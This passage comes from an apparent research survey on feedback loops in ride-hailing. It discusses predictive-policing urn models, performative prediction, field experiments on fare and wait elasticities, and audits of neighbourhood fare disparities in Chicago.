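The model has one platform, but a real district may have several. A rival that serves B well makes the gap smaller for the people who live there. It also raises β for the first platform, because riders can switch when its cars are slow. Where buses and trains are good, riders also leave quickly, so trips drop sharply and g is high. Where they are poor, people put up with long waits, so g is lower and the trip records look better, although these riders are worse off. A small gap in trips is therefore weak evidence that two areas have equally good service.

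Because ρ is a ratio, the model also does not capture growth in the number of drivers. A growing fleet can shorten waits in both areas while A keeps its lead. It would probably also lower β, since extra cars add fewer trips once most riders already have a car nearby. The model holds the elasticities constant, but in a real city they change with the hour, the season and the size of the gap.

The assumption of equal latent demand simplifies matters most. If A has twice as many would-be riders as B, it should have more cars, and someone has to decide how many more. Sending cars in proportion to demand would still leave longer waits in B, because of the square-root law of pickup distance.

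### Runaway feedback in policing

Other algorithms learn from records that their own decisions create. Predictive policing software sends patrols to places where past records suggest crime, and the patrols then record crime in the places they visit. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the commercial product PredPol on data from Oakland and found that it kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained why, using a mathematical model based on drawing coloured balls from an urn.

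One officer covers two districts, represented by red and black balls in an urn. Each day she draws a ball, goes to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back. If she comes across a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is thus the system's running estimate of the red district's share of crime.

If the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Luck in the first few weeks has a lasting effect on the officer's belief, much as a starting gap persists in the two-area model when β is 1. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer ends up going only to the district with 11%, whatever happens early on. This small, constant difference has the same effect as the 10% forecasting error at a loop gain of 1.

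Ensign and colleagues then put estimates of drug use in Oakland into the urn and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software with a limited memory. Based on those estimates, the busier of two regions should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in the model it received all of them.

Residents also report crimes, and those reports don't depend on where the officer went. Adding them to the patrol records reduces the error but doesn't remove it. By the paper's formula, if reports and patrol records count equally, the district with the 10% crime rate gets 46.4% of the patrols, though it has 47.6% of the crime. The closest equivalent in ride-hailing is a rider checking the price. But the formula assumes that residents report crime at the true rate however few patrols they see, while riders who have given up on the app no longer check prices.

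The paper's remedy is to discard records in proportion to attention. If the officer goes to a district 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes she discovers there. In simulation, the urn then settled close to the right split. A ride-hailing platform could do something similar by forecasting from trips per car. In the two-area model, when β is 1, this immediately gives A and B equal weight, which is correct only because their latent demand is equal. Where demand differs, trips per car may not show it. A patrol finds more crime in a district that has more, but where cars are short, a driver completes one trip at a time whether five people are waiting or fifty.

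Policing also differs from ride-hailing in β, the quantity that drives the result. The urn model in effect sets β at 1, because an officer is as likely to find a crime on her hundredth visit to an area as on her first. In ride-hailing, cars in a well-served district eventually compete for the same riders. The urn model is therefore best read as a warning about places where cars are so scarce that each one fills immediately, and it gives no reason to expect a runaway gap in every city.

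### Learning demand from records that stop at supply

A better forecaster could try to estimate the demand it did not observe. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) studies how to split a fixed number of units, such as police officers, between groups when the only people observed are those the units reach. In ride-hailing, if three cars go to a district and one stays idle, demand was two. If all three find riders, demand was at least three. The aim is to reach as many people as possible while keeping the chance of being reached nearly equal across groups. For riders, that would be the chance of getting a car.

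Elzayn and colleagues prove that if the forecaster knows nothing about how demand varies from day to day, no method can guarantee a fair split unless it repeatedly sends each group in turn enough units for half its population. Two districts might have identical demand on every ordinary day and differ only on the rare days when almost everybody wants a car. A forecaster who never sends that many cars can't tell the districts apart, and no platform could afford to send them.

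The problem becomes manageable if demand follows a known distribution. Suppose that requests in a small district follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events, with an average of 4.3 an evening, and that three cars go there. All three find riders on 80% of evenings, and the average number of completed trips is 2.7. A platform that treats completed trips as demand will forecast 2.7. If it assumes a Poisson distribution instead, it can calculate the average demand at which all three cars would find riders on 80% of evenings, which is 4.3.

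Elzayn and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. Each day it estimates every group's average, computes the best fair split for those estimates, and updates the estimates with what the units find. If that split would send no units to some group, the algorithm repeats the previous day's split, because a group that gets no units yields no data and a wrong estimate for it would never change. A platform that learned this way would have to keep some cars in every district, even where its forecast doesn't justify sending any.

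They tested the algorithm on crimes reported in 21 Philadelphia police districts between 2006 and 2016, which fit a Poisson pattern well. Reports averaged about 564 a day and the simulated force had 500 officers, so the records always fell short in some districts. The split still came close to the best fair one well before the 2,000 simulated days ended. The estimates were too low in every district, but by similar proportions, and the split of a fixed number of officers depends mostly on the relative sizes of the districts' estimates.

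Fairness had little effect on the total number of crimes caught in this test. With 400 officers, allowing the chance of catching a crime to differ by four percentage points between districts was enough to avoid any reduction in the total. With only 50 officers, the allowed difference had to be ten points. The test assumed that officers lose no time travelling to their districts, whereas economies of density would make equal service in a quiet area more expensive for a ride-hailing platform.

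The method also requires that demand not react to the allocation, a limit that Elzayn and colleagues point out. In the district described earlier, where 60 of 100 would-be riders request a car and 45 complete a trip, a method like this might correct the forecast link by recovering the 60 requests. It can't correct the request link, because the 25 people who gave up on the app months ago are no longer among those looking for a car.

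### Riders who leave and don't come back

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled the departures directly. Their examples are systems such as speech recognisers, which developers retrain on data from the people who still use them. The number of users in each group changes from round to round:

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

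The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's error rate rises. Developers usually train a model to minimize average error, so a larger group counts for more, gets a lower error rate, and keeps more of its users.

Hashimoto and colleagues ask whether a fair starting point is stable. They start where the numbers of users no longer change, disturb those numbers slightly, and calculate how much the disturbance grows in one round. This growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, and a fair point is stable if the factor is below 1. The loop gain g is this growth factor for two areas and one ratio.

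In one of their examples, half of the users need the answer 1 and half need −1, and the system gives everyone the average of what its current users need. The error is the squared distance from the right answer, and the share who stay is e^(−error). With equal groups the answer is 0, everyone's error is 1, and about 37% of each group stay. If one group is slightly larger, the answer moves towards that group, its error falls and more of its members stay. A small lead grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, each round, and in the end the system serves only one group. Of this factor, about 0.37 is the part of the lead that carries over because some users stay, and the remaining 0.74 comes from the shift in the answer.

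In a larger simulation, two groups of users each gained 1,000 newcomers per round and began with similar, high accuracy. In most runs, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 that group had almost disappeared from the data. The developers never treated the groups differently, but random fluctuations gave one group a small lead, and retraining widened it.

The paper's remedy is to train against the worst plausible mixture of users, which in practice means ignoring small errors and giving extra weight to large ones. This doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. In the simulation, it kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80%. A platform might similarly give extra weight to the longest waits, without using anybody's race or address. Hashimoto and colleagues note that large errors can also come from noise or from people who manipulate the system,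 and that the method can't separate these from errors that affect a badly served minority. Ride-hailing platforms would have the same problem.

They also had about 1,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk retype tweets in either African-American or standard American English with an autocomplete tool, then asked whether they would keep using it. With the remedy, the share willing to continue rose from 0.7 to 0.85 in the African-American English group and fell slightly in the other. Running the whole loop with live users would have cost too much, so the researchers put these answers into their equations to simulate many rounds. The survey therefore measures only whether people said they would stay after one use, and the later rounds come from the model.

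In the two-area model, departures would make β grow with time. B might lose a few trips after a bad week and many more after a bad year, since by then some residents have bought a car or changed their route to work. A β estimated from a few weeks of data would then be too low. How much poor service reduces later use is a question for field experiments. New users have the opposite effect, because people move into B and try the app for the first time however bad last month's service was. This steady inflow keeps B's number of users from falling to zero.

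### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A company trains a model on data and puts it to use, and the data change in response. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. They show that repeated retraining leads to such a model if, roughly, the data react weakly to a change in the model compared with how sharply the measure of error penalises a wrong model. This condition plays the same role as a loop gain below 1.

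Stability concerns the forecast's error, so a stable forecast may still be bad for riders. Suppose that in the district where 60 people request a car, the platform sends exactly as many cars as it forecasts trips, and each car makes one trip. Any forecast from 0 to 60 then comes true. All of these forecasts are stable and have no error, even the forecast of zero, which leaves the district without service. To tell these outcomes apart, the platform would have to measure something other than accuracy, such as the number of unserved requests.

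Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the research since then, distinguish stability from performative optimality, the lowest error that any model can reach on the data it produces. The two can be far apart, as in the survey's pricing example, where average demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people would take a free ride and each dollar on the fare deters four of them. Revenue is highest at $12.50, when 50 riders pay $625 in total. A seller who treats last week's 50 riders as fixed will expect $650 from a fare of $13, but she gets 48 riders and $624. She then treats 48 as fixed and raises the fare again, continuing until she reaches a legal limit or has almost no riders left. Retraining leads her away from the best price because her model does not include riders' response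 to the fare.

In the basic theory, people respond to each new model as if it were the first. The survey also covers a version with memory, in which next period's data depend on both the current model and the current data. That version fits the long-run loop better, because residents who have left the app are still gone when the platform improves its forecast. Memory also affects how long it takes to observe a model's full effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues contrast navigation apps, where traffic adjusts within hours, with lending, where borrowers may need years. If the wait is long and the data must come from real use, they know of no solution. A ride-hailing platform that updates its forecasts weekly would see only the first part of riders' reaction to each change.

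The survey reports no known dataset built by deploying a series of models and recording how the data shifted after each. Building one would be costly and perhaps unethical, and it would cover only the models deployed. Researchers instead use invented response curves, or add an invented response to real data. The theory therefore shows that a loop can be stable or unstable, but the strength of real loops has not been measured.

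A forecast can also make itself wrong. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses route planning in the San Francisco Bay Area as one of its examples. If an app sends many drivers down the fastest road, the road fills up and is no longer the fastest. The paper derives a limit on how wrong such predictions can become from the size of a sample of drivers and the number of them who changed route because of the app. In ride-hailing, some forecasts can make themselves wrong while others make themselves true. A heatmap that shows high earnings in one district draws drivers there, and earnings fall that evening. A forecast of few trips in another district keeps drivers away, so few trips take place. An operator who sees the heatmap correct itself within the hour could easily assume, wrongly, that the whole system corrects itself.

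### Recent models of transport and pricing

Some current transport research still relies on records of completed trips, which are the source of the problem. *Robust identification of drive-by sensing ride-hailing market with Points of Interest monitoring* (2026), which plans the movements of taxis that carry sensors, uses these trips as its baseline demand and leaves out unmet demand and any demand that better service would create. This simplification is reasonable for planning one day, but over many cycles it would be the first assumption of the two-area model.

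The phrase "long-term fairness" may refer to drivers' earnings rather than gaps between areas. Kang, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform*, use it for how evenly those earnings are spread over a week. Their method forecasts future requests so that a driver who earned little on Monday can make it up by Sunday. Riders' demand in their work does not depend on how well the platform served them before.

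Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees*, come closer to the question of who drops out by extending a 2025 model in which surge pricing can drive away price-sensitive users without relieving congestion. Users wait in a virtual queue, as riders do before the platform finds them a driver, and everyone faces the same price. Some users leave faster as the price rises, while others stay at any price. The operator can't tell the two groups apart because it observes only the total length of the queue, the number of arrivals and the number who give up.

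The operator's alternative did the opposite of surge pricing. It charged relatively high prices in quiet periods, then cut them sharply and let the queue grow when the system was overloaded and dropouts reached a set limit. In simulations with light demand, both policies kept dropouts within that limit. With heavy demand, surge pricing drove out price-sensitive users and dropouts exceeded the limit.

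The limit applies to the share of all arriving users who give up, so it does not directly compare the two groups. In the heavy-demand runs, price-sensitive users were 7 of every 11 arrivals. Chen and colleagues compared three limits. The loosest, 60%, would allow nearly all of the price-sensitive users to leave, and the operator earned more with it than with surge. The operator earned least with the strictest limit, 20%.

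The case against surge in these simulations also depends on the assumption that higher prices bring no extra drivers. This corresponds to η = 0 in the two-area model, where surge likewise favours the area that is already ahead. If drivers did respond to price, a price cut during a shortage would reduce the number of cars available. The simulations also assume that past prices don't affect the rate at which new riders arrive, so a rider priced out by surge tonight is as likely as anyone else to request a car tomorrow. The simulations therefore cover the within-day loop but not the long-run loop.

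## Field experiments on how riders and drivers respond

In the two-area model, surge pricing narrows a gap only if drivers respond to pay more strongly than riders respond to fares. Platforms can readily measure both responses because they log every quote and every driver's position, so most of the evidence comes from economists who worked for Uber or Lyft or had access to their records. Each study covers only one or two links of the loop, and none tests the forecast link.

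### Riders and a rounded fare

Surge is high when many people want a car, so comparing busy and quiet hours cannot isolate how riders respond to the fare. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* by using Uber's rounding. In 2015 Uber calculated its surge multiplier to many decimal places but showed riders only steps such as 1.2 and 1.3. A rider whose calculated multiplier was 1.249 saw 1.2, and a rider at 1.251 saw 1.3, though conditions around them were practically the same. Any sudden difference in requests between riders just below and just above the cutoff must therefore come from the fare.

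At that threshold the fare rose by 8.3% and the share of app users who requested a car fell by about 3%, an elasticity of −0.36. Combining all the thresholds gives −0.55, so a 10% higher fare means about 5.5% fewer requests. The data cover 48 million sessions on UberX, Uber's standard service, in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco during the first 24 weeks of 2015. Waits were about eight seconds shorter just above the thresholds, partly because fewer people were requesting cars, but adjusting for the shorter waits hardly changed the estimate.

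Riders in Los Angeles were unusually insensitive to fares, with an elasticity of only −0.33. Estimates varied less by time of week, from −0.46 in quieter weekday daytime hours to −0.66 on weekend days. Frequent riders were more sensitive to the fare than occasional ones.

The estimate describes decisions riders make within a few minutes. A rider who closes the app during a surge and requests a ride an hour later at a lower fare counts as one refusal and one request, so some of the lost requests were only delayed. The sample also includes only people who opened the app, so it leaves out anyone who had already stopped using it.

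Two experiments at Lyft gave almost the same figure by a different method. Between 2015 and 2017, the company randomly varied the fares and waits it showed to 3.7 million customers in 13 US cities, over 14.8 million sessions. *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) uses these experiments to estimate a fare elasticity of −0.59. Both figures measure the average same-day response of American riders.

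### An extra minute of waiting

The Lyft experiments also give the best estimate of how waiting affects requests. Lyft randomly assigned some customers to wait at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds longer than they otherwise would have. A 10% longer wait cut requests by about 0.4%, compared with 5.9% for a 10% higher fare. The average wait was 3.08 minutes and the average price $13.83, according to UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money*, so a 10% longer wait is about 18 seconds and a 10% higher fare is $1.38. Goldszmidt and colleagues put the value of riders' time at $19.38 an hour, or about 32 cents a minute.

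Riders became more sensitive to waiting as the wait grew. Their value of time was also 20% higher in city centres than in suburbs, and higher for people with other transport close by, which fits the earlier point that people with poor public transport put up with long waits. But the experiments started from short waits and mostly added a few minutes, so they do not show how riders respond to the 15-minute pickups of a wild goose chase.

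### Half-price rides for three months

A fare difference that lasts for months could change habits as well as single trips. Christensen, Nino and Osman (2023) tested this in *The Demand for Mobility* by randomly giving Uber riders in Egypt large discounts for three months. With 50% off, riders used Uber more than four times as much. Total travel rose by nearly 49%, so the discount produced new trips as well as shifting existing ones to Uber. In an earlier version with the same title, Christensen and Osman (2021) explain that they measured participants' travel with Google Timeline, which records where a phone has been.

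If halving the price quadruples use, the elasticity is about −2. At the American same-day elasticity of −0.55, halving the price would raise use by less than 50%. The gap is too wide for duration alone to explain. The discount was also far larger than most surges, and Egyptian riders have different incomes and transport options. The discount had a stronger effect on women, who travelled less to begin with and saw public transport as unsafe.

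The experiment changed the price for its participants only, so the supply of cars around them hardly changed. If Uber had halved fares for all of Cairo, requests would have far exceeded the available cars, waits would have grown, and some of the extra riders would have given up. The estimate therefore measures how fares affect requests over three months with service nearly unchanged. Christensen and colleagues also estimate that the gains from cheaper rides would go mostly to the most affluent.

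### After a late trip

The long-run feedback loop depends on whether a bad trip leads riders to request fewer trips the next month, and the evidence on this is much weaker than it first appears.

The most cited figure comes from *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019), which found that riders who had a very late Uber trip and got no apology later spent 5–10% less on the platform. A trip counted as late if it reached the destination later than the app had estimated when the rider ordered. The figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of long waits for pickup, which would be the main problem in a district with few cars.

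Halperin and colleagues estimated the 5–10% by matching late riders to similar riders who took similar trips and arrived on time. They offer the results of this comparison on request rather than setting them out in the paper. The figure does not come from the paper's better-known randomised experiment with 1.5 million riders. Every rider in that experiment had already had a late trip, so it has no punctual group for comparison. Matching can account only for differences that Uber records. For example, if roadworks made a commuter late and then led her to take the train for a month, the matching would wrongly count her missing trips as a reaction to lateness. The 5–10% is therefore only a plausible size for the effect of a bad trip on later use.

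The experiment itself tested how to win those riders back. In six of Uber's largest markets in 2017, riders whose trip was among the latest 5% in their city, usually at least 10 to 15 minutes late, received one of several apologies by email, a $5 coupon, both or neither. Halperin and colleagues then followed them for 84 days. The coupon alone raised spending by about 1.5% in the first week, after subtracting its cost. An apology without money had no significant effect at first, and riders whose apology promised improvement were taking about 1% fewer trips two to three months later. If the 5–10% loss is right, the coupon recovered only a small part of it.

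Experiments at Via, a company whose passengers share vehicles, are closer to the problem of a thin district because they include late pickups. In *Frustration-Based Promotions*, Cohen, Fiszer and Kim (2021) tested compensation after long waits or long journeys in New York, then repeated the test in Washington. They sent riders an apology, a fare refund or a $5 credit towards another ride, and sent a control group nothing. Only the credit significantly increased later use. It worked after long waits but not long journeys, and for frequent and intermediate riders but not infrequent ones.

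Like the Uber experiment, these tests measure the effect of compensation, not the effect of the wait. In a third experiment, Via gave $5 to riders who had not had a bad trip, on the anniversary of their joining, and the money seemed to do less than it did after a long wait. Halperin and colleagues likewise found that a $5 coupon worked better straight after a late trip than at a random time. Both results suggest that the bad trips had reduced riders' goodwill and that compensation could restore some of it. The credit had no measurable effect on infrequent riders, which is discouraging for the long-run loop because they presumably make up many of the remaining customers where service has been poor for years.

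### Drivers who could not see the surge map

The best evidence on how surge moves drivers comes from a fault in Uber's software that temporarily hid the heatmap of surging areas from some drivers in 10 large cities. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* (Lu, Frazier and Kislev, 2018) compares how these drivers' behaviour changed with how it changed among drivers who kept the map. It concludes that seeing the map explains 10–60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. The map drew drivers towards areas with higher surge and increased their revenue on surged trips by up to 70%.

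This is good evidence that the driver link exists, but it does not show how many more drivers come for each extra dollar, because the outage removed information rather than money. The revenue figure also compares drivers who had the map with drivers who didn't. Some of the gain may have come from riders whom the drivers without the map would otherwise have served, in which case a map that everyone can see would raise drivers' total revenue by less.

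Other studies estimate how drivers respond to money, but with less reliable methods. *Understanding working time and relocation choices of ridehailing drivers* (2024) uses an estimated model of drivers' choices to predict the effect of a $16 increase in surge. If surge rises in a driver's current neighbourhood, the share of drivers who carry on working rises by 19 percentage points, and fewer leave for other areas. If it rises in a nearby neighbourhood, only about 10% more carry on working, and some of them move there. Surge therefore keeps drivers in an area better than it attracts them from elsewhere, so it does less for districts that start with few cars.

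Distance is one reason surge pricing has a weaker pull on drivers. Ashkrof and Correia (2022), in *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, presented 576 American drivers with hypothetical choices between waiting, cruising and following the platform's advice. Surge pricing attracted them, but they were less willing to travel to surging areas that were further away. Drivers may behave differently on real trips, when they have to pay for fuel.

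Drivers also respond directly to pickup times, because driving to a pickup is unpaid. *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness* (2021) relates drivers' decisions to switch off the app to pickup times and surge. In one comparison, a seven-minute shorter pickup was worth almost as much to drivers as a surge multiplier of 2. Typical variation in pickup times mattered almost four times as much as typical variation in surge. Drivers also tended to move towards busier areas, with the app on or off. These findings are correlations after statistical controls, but they are consistent with the earlier calculation that a driver in a thin district earns less per hour even when fares are the same.

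### Eight weeks after a fare change

Changes to the base fare last longer than surge pricing, which lasts for minutes. Between June 2014 and January 2017, Uber raised or cut its base fares several times in each of 36 US cities. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) tracked the effects week by week in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*. (This Hall, an Uber economist, is not the Hall who wrote the survey of ride-hailing research.) They compared cities where fares had changed with cities where they had not changed at the time, allowing each city its own trend.

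After a 10% increase, drivers' gross earnings per hour were about 6% higher in the first week. By the eighth week the gain was about 1% and indistinguishable from zero. Drivers had responded to the better pay by working more, which left each of them with fewer trips. The researchers' longer-run estimates for a 10% increase show where the money went:

| Outcome | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Average surge multiplier | −2% |
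| Share of working time with a passenger | −7% |
| Median wait for a car | −6% |
| Total hours of passenger travel | −2.5% |
| Drivers' gross earnings per hour | +0.7%, not clearly different from zero |

The changes in the first two rows nearly cancel the fare increase, since 1.10 × 0.98 × 0.93 is almost 1. If passengers travelled 2.5% fewer hours and drivers spent 7% less of their time carrying them, drivers must have responded by working about 5% more hours.

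The fall in travel is smaller than the same-day estimates predict. After the drop in surge, riders paid about 8% more, which at an elasticity of −0.55 should have cut requests by more than 4%. Hall and colleagues suggest that shorter waits compensated for the higher price, but by Lyft's estimate, a 6% shorter wait would bring back only about 0.3% of requests. Competition may account for some of the rest, since they have limited evidence that rivals matched Uber's fare changes, which would have given riders less reason to switch. Although the comparison with Egypt suggests that riders respond more strongly as time passes, this result is a reason not to assume they always do.

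Uber chose when and where to change fares, and its pricing team looked mainly at how busy drivers were, so the design is weaker than a randomized experiment. Hall and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between cities and found no sign that the cities were already following different trends before their fares changed. Results were similar for fare cuts and fare increases.

The study describes whole cities and leaves out places where prices varied substantially within the city, so it provides no evidence on movements between neighbourhoods. Its fare changes also came before Uber separated riders' fares from drivers' pay. Today Uber could raise fares without raising drivers' pay, and drivers might then not work the extra hours that shortened waits in the study.

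### What a driver earns after the drop-off

In theory, drivers will avoid trips to quiet places when fares ignore the destination. Records from Austin can be used to check how much the destination costs them. Uber and Lyft left the city for a year from May 2016, and RideAustin, a local company that took about a third of the market, released its trip data. Zuniga-Garcia, Tec and colleagues (2018) analysed 1.4 million of those trips in *Evaluation of Ride-Sourcing Search Frictions and Driver Productivity*. They compared trips that began in the same place and ended in different ones, calculating each driver's hourly earnings over that trip and the next, including the unpaid time in between. Drivers who start in the same place differ little except in the trip they happen to get, so differences in their earnings mostly reflect the destination.

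Drivers who started from the same place went on to earn different amounts, and the length of the trip affected their earnings more than the neighbourhood where it ended. Short trips paid the least, even when they ended where demand was high, and surge pricing widened the differences.

Multiplying fares during a surge widens the gap in hourly pay between short and long trips. At RideAustin's standard rates, a driver earned $1.50 per trip plus $0.25 a minute and $0.99 a mile, so a two-mile trip of 8 minutes paid $5.48 and a ten-mile trip of 25 minutes paid $17.65. If each trip follows 15 unpaid minutes of waiting and driving to the pickup, the short one earns about $14 an hour and the long one $26. Doubling both fares raises these to $29 and $53. Adding a fixed $6 to each fare instead would raise them to $30 and $35, which is an argument for the fixed-sum surge that Uber later introduced for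 drivers.

This suggests that the type of trip a neighbourhood's residents take may matter as much as where they live. A district where most rides are a mile or two to a clinic or supermarket would be unattractive to drivers even if it were next to the centre. The Austin study measured what drivers earned, not which trips they refused, so it does not show whether they acted on this. RideAustin's trips were also mostly in the evening and at weekends, so commuting may look different.

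### Differences between neighbourhoods

The main elasticities above are averages for whole cities or groups of cities, and none is broken down by neighbourhood income or race. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues divide riders by city, hour and experience with Uber. The Lyft study compares cities with different average wages, and city centres with suburbs. Experiments that vary riders' names have measured how drivers' cancellations differ by race, but not how riders respond to fares.

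The closest evidence comes from a tax increase. On 6 January 2020, Chicago raised its charge on ride-hailing trips from $0.72 to $3.00 for daytime trips that began or ended in a downtown zone, and to $1.25 for all others. Leccese (2024), in *Taxing Ride-sharing*, compared weekday fares and trips just before and just after the increase, adjusting for the season and ending the comparison on 19 February, before the pandemic. He classified a community area as Black, Hispanic, white or Asian if at least 60% of its residents belonged to that group.

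The tax rose by $0.53 or $2.28. Fares rose by between $0.91 and $2.44 a trip from Black areas, depending on the destination, and by between $0.72 and $2.06 from white areas. Fares therefore often rose by more than the tax did. The number of trips fell only in Black and Hispanic areas.

Leccese attributes the larger fare increases to a lack of alternatives, since a company can pass on more of a tax where riders have no good bus service and no car. Hall adopts this explanation in his survey and describes demand in such neighbourhoods as highly inelastic. The trip counts are hard to reconcile with it, because riders cut back in Black and Hispanic areas. Demand looked inelastic in white areas, where fares rose and trips did not fall. University of Michigan's *Would a $1 rideshare fee affect wealthier or working-class Philadelphians more*, an account of research on Chicago's fees, gives the opposite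 explanation: people on low incomes already find ride-hailing expensive, so a further charge drives more of them away.

Both explanations could hold within the same area, with some people paying because they have no alternative and others staying at home because they can't pay. The trip counts also don't isolate riders' behaviour, since drivers may have moved after the tax too. Chicago's experience shows that a similar shock can reduce use in one group's neighbourhoods and not in another's, but it doesn't provide a separate elasticity for each group that is reliable enough to use in a model.

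### The sizes that matter for a gap

For a single day in an American city, a 1% rise in fares deters about 0.55–0.6% of requests. The base-fare study implies that drivers work about 0.5% more hours for each 1% increase in the base fare, once the market has settled. If riders and drivers responded this way to a fare difference between two neighbourhoods, surge would barely change the gap between them in the two-area model, because attracting drivers and losing riders would roughly cancel out. Drivers can cross town more easily than they can work longer hours, so their response to a local difference is probably stronger than 0.5, and the outage study supports that. The response would need to be stronger still in a district far from where drivers are, because distance deters them.

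A district that is short of cars every evening has a lasting fare difference, though, and riders' response to that could be anywhere from 0.25, as in the whole-city results, to 2, as in Egypt. If drivers respond to a 1% rise in pay by 1%, and the other assumptions from the earlier examples also hold, a rider response of 0.55 gives a loop gain of about 0.28 and the gap closes quickly, while a response of 2 gives a loop gain of 1 and the gap never closes. The Egyptian figure is probably too high for a modest fare difference in Chicago, but any rider response above 1 would make surge counterproductive in this example.

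Waits have a much smaller effect on the same day. Under the square-root law, a district with a quarter as many idle cars has pickup times up to twice as long, and by Lyft's average estimate, doubling a three-minute wait reduces requests by only about 3%. A platform therefore can't learn much from same-day requests about how badly it serves a district.

The loss from bad trips is larger but builds up slowly. Suppose one rider in five has a very bad trip each month in the badly served district, and one in ten elsewhere. If such a trip cuts later spending by 5–10%, the district loses 0.5–1% of its demand each month relative to the rest of the city. The shortfall stays at about that size if riders forget within a few weeks, but reaches 6–11% after a year if they never return to their old habits, even before the platform forecasts lower demand and sends fewer cars.

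## Audits of fares by neighbourhood and by customer

The field experiments measure how people respond to a fare difference, but not whether fares differ between neighbourhoods or who pays more. To look for such differences, some auditors compare recorded fares across the neighbourhoods of a whole city, and others ask many people to price one route at about the same time. Both groups see fares but not how many drivers were nearby or how many people had given up on getting a car, so they can find a disparity more easily than they can explain it.

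### A hundred million trips in Chicago

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report their trips and publishes the records without identifying riders. Pandey and Caliskan (2020), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, used these records for the first large audit of ride-hailing fares by neighbourhood. They began with 100.7 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019. About 68 million remained after they removed rides shared by passengers going the same way and records with missing data.

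Each trip record gives the fare, the duration, and the census tracts where the trip began and ended. A census tract has about 1,200 to 8,000 residents, and the US Census Bureau estimates their race, age, schooling and income. The records don't describe the rider, so a person who paid a high fare in a mostly Black tract may have been a white visitor.

Pandey and Caliskan averaged the fare per mile in each of 1,159 tracts, once for trips that began there and once for trips that ended there. They then compared groups of tracts using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values are spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mostly white tracts average $2.60 a mile, mostly non-white tracts average $2.75, and the standard deviation across all tracts is 50 cents. Then

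d = (2.60 − 2.75) / 0.50 = −0.3

Tracts with less of an attribute always come first in the subtraction, so a negative d means fares per mile rise with the attribute. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, whatever the sign.

Splitting tracts at 50% non-white is arbitrary, so the two researchers moved the cut-off t from the lowest share in the city to the highest and calculated d each time. The combined effect size is the weighted average of all these values:

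combined effect = Σ w(t) d(t) / Σ w(t)

The weight w(t) is larger where d is more precise, for instance because both groups contain many tracts. Statisticians use the same kind of average to pool separate studies, but here every cut-off reuses the same tracts.

| Attribute of the tract | Fare per mile, pickups | Fare per mile, drop-offs | Trips per square metre, drop-offs | Seconds per mile, drop-offs |
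| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of non-white residents | −0.22 | −0.32 | 0.23 | −0.31 |
| Share below the poverty line | −0.19 | −0.28 | 0.26 | −0.25 |
| Share over 40 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Share with no more than a high-school education | 0.24 | 0.15* | 0.69 | 0.08* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Fares per mile were therefore higher in tracts with more non-white or poor residents, and lower in tracts with more residents who were over 40 or had less schooling. The share of non-citizens made no significant difference. The paper's main figures of −0.32, −0.28 and 0.69 are for drop-offs, but its education figure of 0.24 is for pickups.

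An effect of 0.32 is small. If fares in two groups of tracts followed bell curves of equal width, a random tract from the more expensive group would have the higher fare about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. For the age effect, it would be about 69 times in 100. The racial difference is largely between very white tracts and all others. Fares in tracts with less than 5% non-white residents were about 1.1 standard deviations lower than in the rest, and the difference shrank as the cut-off rose, levelling out once the cut-off reached about 40%.

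Pandey and Caliskan repeated the calculation with the lowest and highest values within the census's margins of error. The racial effect on drop-offs stayed between −0.29 and −0.35. The poverty effect on pickups lost significance both times, and the racial effect on pickups lost it once, so the results for drop-offs are more reliable. The significance test also picks tracts at random, as if they were unrelated, but neighbouring tracts share roads, drivers and surges, which probably makes all the results look more certain than they are.

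### Fewer trips, higher fares

Across the city, fares per mile were much higher where trips were frequent, which is what surge pricing would produce. The effect of trip density was −1.57, several times the size of the racial effect. Tracts with more non-white or poor residents had fewer trips, so their fares should have been lower, but they were higher. Pandey and Caliskan call this an anomaly.

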